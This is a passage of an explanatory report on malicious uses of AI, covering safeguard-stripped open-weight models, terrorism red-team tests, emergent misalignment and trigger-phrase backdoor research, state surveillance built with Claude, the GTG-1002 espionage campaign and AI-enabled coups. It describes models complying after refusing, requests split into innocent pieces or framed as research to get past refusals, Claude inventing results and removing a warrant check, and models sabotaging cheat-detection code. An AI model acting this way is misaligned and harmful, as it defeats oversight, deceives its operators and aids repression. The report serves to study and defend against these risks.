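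How much a malicious builder gains this way depends on how good the published models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills higher, at 6 to 7 months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cyber at release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

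All these estimates depend on which tests the evaluators choose. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. One possible reason is that developers train with well-known tests in mind. If the paper's conclusion is right, the general lag is closer to eight months than four.

Either way, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model stays out of reach for only a few months. That gives companies and governments some time to prepare, provided they notice the ability and use the time.

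The size of some models is another obstacle for individuals. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. But *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in *CTC Sentinel*, points out that someone with enough hardware could run an altered copy in a permissive country and sell access to anybody with an account. Individuals can run smaller models themselves. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

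### What happens when the safeguards are gone

People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and many publish the altered copies. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran two rounds of tests during 2026 to see what these copies would do.

Tech Against Terrorism announced the pilot in July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). It covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Testers sent each request once, in English, and did not follow up or try to get round a refusal. They worded each request in three ways, with the user declaring a harmful purpose, giving no purpose or claiming to be a researcher. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports 2,339 graded answers.

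About a third of the answers gave what the testers considered usable help beyond an ordinary web search. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was identical. Fifteen per cent of all answers began with a refusal but then supplied the material. Two of the 27 models were copies without safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

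The pilot tried to measure uplift, which the GAO had left out of its investigation. As a baseline, an automated agent searched the web and assembled what a competent person might find in a similar time. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that, by this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. This is better evidence than a count of refusals, but comparing texts can't show whether a person with the better one would get any further in practice. The organisation that designed the test also graded the answers.

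The second round, in October, used 627 requests and ranked 134 models. A model failed if it gave a single complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. It also failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently, a score that gave more weight to graver subjects. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Only two provisionally passed, and LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* identifies both as Anthropic's.

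Most of the 134 models refused most requests from users who said they were terrorists. Those users got a usable response just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for users who said they were safety researchers. All but two models failed the test, but a strict pass mark over 627 requests will fail nearly any model. Even one that wrongly complies with one request in 200 has about a 96 per cent chance of doing so at least once. A strict standard is defensible, since a patient attacker can also ask 627 questions.

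All 13 altered copies that the testers included in the ranking round failed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. When a tester said they intended to commit mass harm and asked about setting up a fake charity, the original model refused, while the altered copy praised the plan and listed 20 tactics.

A model that scores 3 will answer almost anything, but its answers may not be good. CBS News notes that the test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". Llama 3.1 8B was a modest model even when it was new, and removing safeguards can make a model less capable. More worryingly, over the summer the testers found copies of a new Alibaba model, advertised as safeguard-free, within a day of its release. They ran one on a laptop, and it answered requests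 about a biological toxin and explosives. They did not establish that anyone could have made either from the answers.

### One chatbot among 29,000

By late September 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, held more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. A repository is a folder of files, and several may hold versions of the same model, so there may be fewer distinct models than repositories. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the number of models altered by one popular method had risen from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000.

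Despite this supply of altered models, Tech Against Terrorism found only one extremist chatbot in use. A self-described National Socialist had taken a model with its safeguards removed, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a code. The organisation found no other evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the altered models.

Two other cases are borderline for this finding. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by WXXI News, a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. The second case is Arya, a chatbot run by Gab, a social network popular with the far right. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026),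 recounts that Arya told a user worried about migrant crime to "Arm your household now". Because Arya is a company's public product, it may fall outside what Tech Against Terrorism was looking for. Whether it counts as malicious AI depends on what Gab intended.

By contrast, Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which ordinary AI tools served as assistants in terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but a link doesn't establish that AI caused those deaths, and some of the attackers would surely have killed without it. People who want help with violence have mostly asked the chatbots everyone else uses, which fits what former Boko Haram members described.

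The gap between 29,000 repositories and one chatbot has two possible explanations. Extremists may have little interest in altered models because the standard ones are better and meet their needs. Or they may be using altered models undetected, since investigators would learn of a model on a private laptop mainly after an arrest. The evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right, but it strongly suggests that the large supply of altered models has not led to a large number of visible attacks.

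Criminals seeking money adopted altered models sooner. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code that its maker advertised on a criminal forum. He reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and claimed to have trained it on data about malware. He closed the service the following month, after the journalist Brian Krebs published his identity, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later versions and concluded that one ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight French model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, also describes criminals running such models behind paid services. Even a weak model is worth paying for, because a fraudster needs only a fluent letter that a few recipients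 believe.

### Hugging Face's reply

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers of open-weight models to test, before release, how hard their safeguards are to remove. It also wants sites such as Hugging Face to keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of their search results and to require proof of identity from anyone who downloads one. It doesn't want to ban open-weight models.

Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates its site and acts against models that break its rules. He welcomed the test as one signal among many but called some of the recommendations "incompatible with open research" and said they could make the wider system less safe. He also argued that a model without safeguards is not necessarily harmful, because safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some useful ones. As an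 example, he cited Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. The company asked advanced closed models for help, but they refused because they classified the work as an attack, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

The example works well for open weights but less well for altered copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2, and neither account suggests that anyone had removed its safeguards. WXXI News better supports Jernite's point. It quotes researchers who say that police can use unrestricted models to simulate attacks and security companies can use them to study criminals. Those users could presumably prove who they are, so requiring identification would inconvenience them much less than a ban would, though it would do little about copies already in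 circulation.

A programmer who develops software for removing safeguards made a more political argument to the same outlet. He said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. That worry is reasonable, but it is mainly about who controls the strongest AI, and a small model that will help a stranger plan a bombing does very little to reduce the advantage of the powerful.

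### ChaosGPT and what agents can do now

ChaosGPT shows how little an AI agent with a harmful goal achieves if it lacks the ability to carry it out. An anonymous user set it up in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to choose a next step and carry it out. The user gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and establishing global dominance, and let it run without asking permission between steps.

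It searched the web for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1961. It then tried to recruit a second AI agent, which ran on an older OpenAI model and declined to help. It also tweeted about the bomb and how destructive humans are, and gained several thousand followers before Twitter suspended the account.

The plan never got beyond reading and posting. ChaosGPT could search, write files and send tweets, but it had no means of moving a bomb. GPT-4 also produced steps that were sensible individually but didn't add up to progress, and it could not reliably notice a mistake and go back. ChaosGPT's creator may well have meant the project as a joke or a warning.

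Agents have improved a great deal since. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, while later models succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. Recent tests use longer tasks, such as the simulated 32-step cyberattack in a joint British and American evaluation described in *Guardrails Under Test*. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17.

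In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A model's inability to carry out physical steps matters least in hacking, so if somebody gave ChaosGPT's instructions to a model like GLM-5.3, it would still have no bomb, but it could do real damage to computers.

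### Whether a harmful model would serve its maker

So far the altered models have simply done whatever the user asks. A builder might also want a model with hostile aims of its own, or might produce one by accident. An experiment from early 2025 suggests that producing such a model is surprisingly easy but hard to control.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each, a user asked for ordinary code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the exchanges involved violence or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code and used another model to grade the answers.

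On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful ("misaligned") answers about 20 per cent of the time. It recommended that AI enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders and gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6 per cent, so the larger figure partly reflects the choice of questions. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent in some models.

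The researchers also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on the same flawed code, but with the requests changed so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. Both models stayed normal, so the flaws alone weren't enough to produce the result. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering, and slipping a flaw into a stranger's code without telling them implies a bad character.

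In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. That model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than once in 1,000 times when it was absent. A buyer or inspector who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Some of those in their paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, had only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that affected models contained a pattern of activity associated with villainous characters in the training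 text, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

A model trained on flawed code would be unreliable for a terrorist in at least one respect, because it might refuse to help him build a bomb or give him a wrong answer that could hurt him. When Betley and colleagues tested such a model, it still refused most openly harmful requests, yet it gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. They also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests, and it behaved almost the opposite way. It did what users asked and was much less hostile otherwise.

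*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) found something similar. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tests during training. When later asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, the model tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class had in the earlier experiment.

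This is less reassuring for a malicious builder than for everyone else, but he could still do harm. The results suggest that a model stays loyal when its training examples are open about what is being asked and done. If the examples show a user asking for something harmful and getting it, the model will probably become a compliant tool, and altered models of that sort are free to download. If they show deception, the model may learn to deceive its owner as well. A builder who wants a system to deceive other people for months, in a fraud or a propaganda campaign, would have more cause to worry. How such a system would treat him over that time is unknown, since the experiments used short questions and artificial tasks.

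Yampolskiy treated malice and mistake as separate causes of danger, but both are present when somebody trains a model to do limited harm and gets one that is hostile to everybody. A builder who simply wants destruction would mind that outcome less.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove safeguards after a model's release, a developer might do better never to train the model on the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and then a small model to classify the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

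The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on everything else. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, and withstood fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after initial training.

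Overcoming that resistance costs very little. By the rule of six, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine chip-hours, or $40 at the highest price in the table. The main obstacle is finding and assembling the text, the equivalent of more than 200 million words on the right subjects. Somebody able to choose it well already knows a good deal of what the model was supposed to provide.

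Filtering has clear limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, so an agent that can search the web or read a stolen manual gets around part of the defence. They tested small models with multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it needs to be useful. Filtering also does little to make a model less willing to help with harm that requires no dangerous facts, such as writing a threatening letter or a recruitment speech. The neo-Nazi who charged $14.88 was selling encouragement as much as information.

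Filtering also depends on the developer, who must do it before the expensive part of training. Every company with a capable open-weight model would have to filter, since an attacker can choose the model with the most knowledge. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded.

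## Authoritarian governments and AI for repression

A government with a harmful aim can order its own AI model instead of looking for one that somebody else has left unprotected. Almost no armed group could afford to train a leading model, but a large state could pay for it out of its police budget. A state can also hire engineers on ordinary contracts and keep a project running for a decade. American export controls make the best chips harder for China or Iran to buy, but much of the AI that police use needs far less compute than a leading language model.

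Governments also have the advantages of data and legal cover. They can require everyone who lives under them to hand over a photograph, fingerprints and a phone number. Because they write the law, their police can buy surveillance systems through public tenders, while a terrorist cell would have to hide any files it kept on thousands of its enemies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a contract from August 2018 in which a municipal police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a face-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

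### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, ran much of their surveillance through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The platform was part of what the government calls the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism, which targeted the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that connected officials to the platform, then spent about a year reverse engineering it to work out what it was designed to do.

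The platform combined records that most governments keep separate. It tracked people through their phones, vehicles and identity cards, and monitored their use of electricity and petrol stations. The authorities also collected personal details ranging from blood type and height to political affiliation and "religious atmosphere". The platform targeted 36 types of people for data collection, including those who had stopped using a smartphone, those who didn't socialise with their neighbours, and those who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". In the same campaign, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65.

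Small things could trigger an alert. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the app notified officials nearby, who chose a reason for the mismatch from a drop-down menu and decided whether the police should investigate. When someone took a long trip abroad, officials questioned the traveller or the traveller's relatives and searched the traveller's phone. When officials lost track of a phone, they looked into what its owner was doing. In some investigations they searched phones for any of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp. People could also come under suspicion just for travelling with somebody on a watch list, or for being related to someone who had recently got a new phone number.

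As a result, some people could no longer move around freely, because checkpoints stopped them according to the threat level the authorities had assigned them. One man set off an alarm in a shopping mall a week after leaving a detention centre. He told the police he had been released because he was innocent, and they advised him to stay away from public places. The platform also generated lists of people for officials to consider for detention, under official guidance that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and interrogators tortured or otherwise mistreated some of them. A student told Human Rights Watch that her mother was in a political education camp for using someone else's SIM card.

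The code is strong evidence of what the designers wanted, but it can't show how many alerts the platform raised, how often they were wrong by its own standards, or how many people were in the camps because of it. Our knowledge of the consequences depends on interviews with former residents, whose names Human Rights Watch withheld to protect them. The state-owned military contractor that developed the platform did not reply to the group's questions.

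Little in these triggers needs machine learning. Comparing a car owner's name with the name of the person at the pump takes only a database query, which was already possible in the 1990s. The harm came from the breadth of the data, the number of police who acted on it, and the absence of anyone who could overrule them. The IJOP is therefore weaker evidence of the power of AI than its reputation suggests, but it shows a good deal about what a state can do with a fairly crude system.

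It also took a great deal of labour, because officials had to visit people, fill in forms, and go through phones and files. The need for labour limited earlier police states too. East Germany's Stasi employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of some 16 million, and much of their work was reading and writing reports.

### Chatbots in the Chinese security bureaucracy

Language models can do much of that reading and writing. A September 2026 report from Anthropic provides some detailed evidence that Chinese security agencies use them this way. It describes four Chinese surveillance operations among those the company shut down between January and July.

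In one group of accounts, the cyber police of a Chinese city used Claude Code to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau in the same group had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual on its method.

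A police academy student in the same group asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". The control measures included intercepting people on their way to file a complaint, summoning them for questioning and monitoring their messages.

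Another operation looks like the religious affairs desk of an intelligence service, run by one person. The operator had Claude fill in templates on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, with a heading for anything officials could use as leverage. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. If so, this is the largest uplift in any of the surveillance cases. But the case study doesn't give the source of that figure or the old teams' output, and a templated summary may contain much less than what an analyst used to write.

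A third operation used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite them as briefings for officials. One clerk with good English could do this work. Anthropic found no new capabilities in this case but thought it was notable for how routine the work had become.

These cases are an unusual sample, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and can see only what happens on its own service. Chinese agencies can use Chinese models, some of them open-weight and nearly as capable, without any American company knowing. The accounts do show that some officials or their contractors preferred a foreign product enough to break the rules to use it. The evidence of links to the state also varies in strength. Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor for government clients was behind the news briefings.

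### Iran's case files and Mali's phone network

Anthropic also reports banning 16 accounts belonging to two connected units, which it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. The organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year.

The organisation reported that number itself, and it may have wanted to impress its superiors. It works out at 17 or 18 people a day, which a national organisation could manage without AI. Anthropic also does not say how many of the 6,388 profiles involved Claude. The figure therefore measures the size of the customer rather than the harm that the model did.

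The operators had Claude build a web interface for a case-management system called Arman, which was probably under government control. A file in Arman held the subject's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, together with a tab marked "action". They also ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. (Elsewhere in its report Anthropic puts this at "hundreds of thousands" of posts, which is generous rounding.)

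The second unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude in place of an engineering department. The unit's main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that collected the identities of social network users in bulk. Other tools identified the owner of a phone number or the person behind an anonymous messaging account. Both units fed their results into Arman.

Claude refused when the operators openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it wrote much of the software. A request to repair a form in a case-management system looks the same whether the system tracks hospital patients or dissidents. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user in the report, who had more success after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

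The most ambitious system in Anthropic's report is Lakana 360, a surveillance platform in Mali. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service, built it using Claude. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can identify people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform was running on local machines with a local model, so the ban did not affect it. The Yemen cell had kept its simulation tools in much the same way, but it still had to build a missile, while Mali's intelligence service already had access to the phone networks.

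China could always afford engineers. But if one consultant with an AI subscription can now do the work of a software team, as this case suggests, poor governments can get some of what only rich ones could buy before.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Governments also use AI against foreigners. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. They told Claude it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences.

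Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at four to six points in each attack, mainly to approve the next stage. Claude also invented results, and sometimes reported that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders search for the same intruder. Outsiders could not check the attribution or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and some suspected the claims were marketing. Others pointed out that the attackers had relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

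The complaint about evidence was fair, and Anthropic's later report partly addresses it. The report lists indicators for several hacking operations. Microsoft had already published its own account of one of them, a Russian campaign against more than 20 organisations, which explained how the attackers used hotel wifi to steal data. Anthropic also says that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software reproduces much of what GTG-1002 did. This makes the original story easier to believe, but the percentages are still Anthropic's own estimates of what happened on its servers.

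### Does repression pay for useful AI?

The case for expecting malicious AI begins with ordinary customers, who pay for technology that other people abuse. Beraja and colleagues asked whether a government's spending on control also improves the products that everyone else buys. They studied face recognition in China, which they could follow unusually closely because public bodies there publish their contracts and companies register their software.

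They gathered 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events, almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software releases of 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI. About 28,000 of the contracts were between those companies and public security agencies. The basic test was a regression on prefectures, the administrative areas below a province:

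AI<sub>i,t+1</sub> = β × Unrest<sub>i,t</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + controls + error

*i* is a prefecture and *t* is a quarter of a year. α accounts for anything that affected the whole country in that quarter, and γ accounts for permanent differences between prefectures. β then measures whether police buy more AI than usual in the quarter after unusually high unrest.

Something else, such as an economic slump, might cause both the unrest and the police purchasing. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis using unrest predicted from the weather instead of actual unrest. Weather affects whether people protest, especially when there are already protests elsewhere in the country, but there is no obvious reason a thunderstorm would affect police purchasing except through the protests. The effect was larger in this analysis.

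They also used the weather to test whether the technology works, by comparing how much unrest protest-friendly weather produced in prefectures whose police had accumulated more or less AI. The table gives the main results. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest rises by 1 SD | Police AI purchases rise by 0.20 SD in the next quarter (0.35 to 0.38 using weather) |
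| Police AI stock is 1 SD higher | Protest-friendly weather produces about a quarter less unrest |
| Combined stock of AI and cameras is 1 SD higher | Protest-friendly weather produces over half less unrest |
| A company wins its first police contract after local unrest | About 10 more software products within two years, about 5 of them commercial |
| The same | The company becomes about three times as likely to start exporting |

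The evidence for the first result is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker, because the estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report. As a check, they tested AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. This gives the second result some support, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. In the regression that combines AI with cameras, prefectures also had more unrest in average weather as their stocks of this equipment grew, perhaps because police buy it where they expect trouble.

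The commercial result has a similar weakness, because a company that wins a police contract may already be growing. When the researchers compared police contracts with other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest, the police contracts led to almost 10 more products. After they controlled for company and contract size, the difference fell to 4 and was no longer significant, although it remained significant in the version based on weather. They argue that this control removes part of the real effect, because police money helps a company partly through the size of the contract.

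The study gives good reason to think that Chinese police money helped to develop commercial products, and some reason to think that the AI reduced protest. It doesn't directly test whether commercial demand contributes to repression, but only 14 per cent of the companies ever won a public security contract, so the police were buying from an industry in which most companies had other customers. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability or that repression is the main source of the country's innovation. Their data end before police could buy a language model.

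### Ruling without willing soldiers

Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that, at the extreme, replacing people with AI could let a very small group seize or keep power without the willing help of soldiers and officials.

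The argument depends on how people take power now. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with the paper's first author, also begins there. A dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who process the orders and engineers who keep the networks running, and if enough of them refuse, he fails. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

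1. Advanced AI, together with drones and robots, could do much of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. Whoever controls these systems could make them loyal to one person. A head of state might do it openly, by putting military AI under his direct command. An insider might do it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into systems that others then deploy.
3. For a time, a few people in one company or government might have sole access to the most capable AI, and could use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who opposed them.
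4. So a small group could take power even though most of the people whose help it once needed would have refused.

The secret route sounds far-fetched, but its technical core already exists in miniature, in Betley and colleagues' model with the trigger phrase.

The argument matters even if AI replaces only some people. Suppose a coup needs 100 commanders, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 per cent. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to 10, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side looks likely to win.

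One objection is that the machines don't exist. No army can hold a city with robots, and police AI has so far moved officers to desks rather than replacing them. Davidson and colleagues would accept this, since their argument is about systems much more capable than today's. But it means that nothing in Xinjiang, Iran or Mali is evidence for the later steps of their argument.

Another is that repressive governments have rarely run short of willing people. The IJOP relied on thousands of officials who followed the app's instructions. AI that never disobeys would save a secure dictatorship money but change little else. It would matter most where security forces might refuse orders, because such refusals have brought governments down.

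A ruler who replaces his generals with AI also puts himself at risk. He has to trust the AI completely, because he no longer has people who could switch it off if it resisted. If its training went wrong in a way he didn't notice, he might have removed every obstacle to the AI taking power itself. He would also depend on the engineers who maintain it, though a few dozen engineers are easier to watch than an army. These risks might deter a cautious ruler, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the AI, endangering the whole country as well as himself.

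Davidson and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. The record on refusals is poor so far. Claude refused to help the police academy student at first, but gave way when the student tried again. By contrast, a soldier who won't fire on a crowd seldom changes his mind because an officer rephrases the order. The other two measures require somebody with authority over the ruler. They might protect a democracy that adopts them in time, but nobody can impose them in an established dictatorship.

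### Democracies, war and the same model

Democracies also use AI for military force. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American commanders used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the US attack on Iran at the end of February 2026. It is not publicly known how much Claude's output influenced any particular strike. At the time, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon because it would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It was not objecting to other military uses, including help with choosing targets.

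In its September report, Anthropic says it banned a user linked to Iran who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region. Both users appear to have wanted help finding the enemy's forces.

One can reasonably defend treating them differently, because American commanders, unlike Iranian ones, answer at least in principle to courts, a legislature, a free press and voters. The two uses that Anthropic refused are also ones that could weaken those checks. But the checks mainly protect Americans and do very little for an Iranian family living beside a building that somebody has wrongly identified as a barracks. A definition of malicious AI that judges harm from the victim's point of view, as Brundage and colleagues' does, has to count harm to that family.

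The remaining Chinese operation in Anthropic's report is hard to classify for a different reason. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur armed units, which had recently joined the new Syrian army and which China regards as terrorists. The recruitment alone might pass as ordinary espionage, since most intelligence services would try to recruit sources inside an armed group they considered hostile. However, the operator went beyond that by picking out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could threaten, and by planning a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad.

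### Telling repression from lawful security

That case suggests judging each part of a system by what it does, because judging the government behind it is rarely conclusive. Under international human rights law, a state that intrudes on someone's privacy needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the intrusion must be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Governments generally claim to meet this standard, so it helps to turn it into questions that can be answered from documents or code.

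One way to distinguish repression from ordinary policing is to check what triggers an alert. The IJOP flagged people for long holidays, new phone numbers and borrowed cars, all of them legal, whereas a search for a named murder suspect starts from a crime. An investigator can also ask whether the same conduct would draw police attention to a government supporter. The Iranian unit that searched 155,216 tweets produced a list of opposition and diaspora accounts, which is hard to explain as a search for criminals.

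Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain surveillance records. According to Anthropic, Lakana 360 originally checked for a warrant before it wrote a dossier, but Claude removed the requirement from that part of the software at the operator's request. This is very clear evidence of intent, because someone had to choose to remove a legal safeguard. The system could also keep the data it collected indefinitely.

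It also matters whether the person concerned can find out and object. The man at the shopping mall could not clear his name even after the police let him go. Every surveillance system makes errors, so one that gives people no way to correct them will punish innocent people even if its operators mean well.

Democracies can fail these tests too. A police force that searches everyone's messages without a warrant fails the second one even under an elected government, and secret programmes in democracies have done so before. The tests also fit war badly, because armies don't get a judge's approval before they fire. Under the law of war, commanders must instead distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. If AI proposes targets faster than officers can check them, their approval becomes a formality. An outside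 investigator would therefore want to know how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

All of this depends on being able to see how the system works. Human Rights Watch could examine the IJOP because a copy of the app was publicly available. Anthropic knows about the missing warrant check because the consultant in Bamako wrote the code using a model on Anthropic's servers. An open-weight model on his own computer could probably have made the same change, and no company would have had a record of it.

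## Aum Shinrikyo: a cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction

Aum Shinrikyo was one of the few private organisations to have great wealth, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. It spent about five years trying to make weapons of mass destruction. It had far more expertise than Boko Haram, so its record is a good test of what a determined group can build without a state's support.

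Much of what is known about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The former leaders were describing work more than 15 years old, so some details are uncertain.

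### A rich cult with a prophecy

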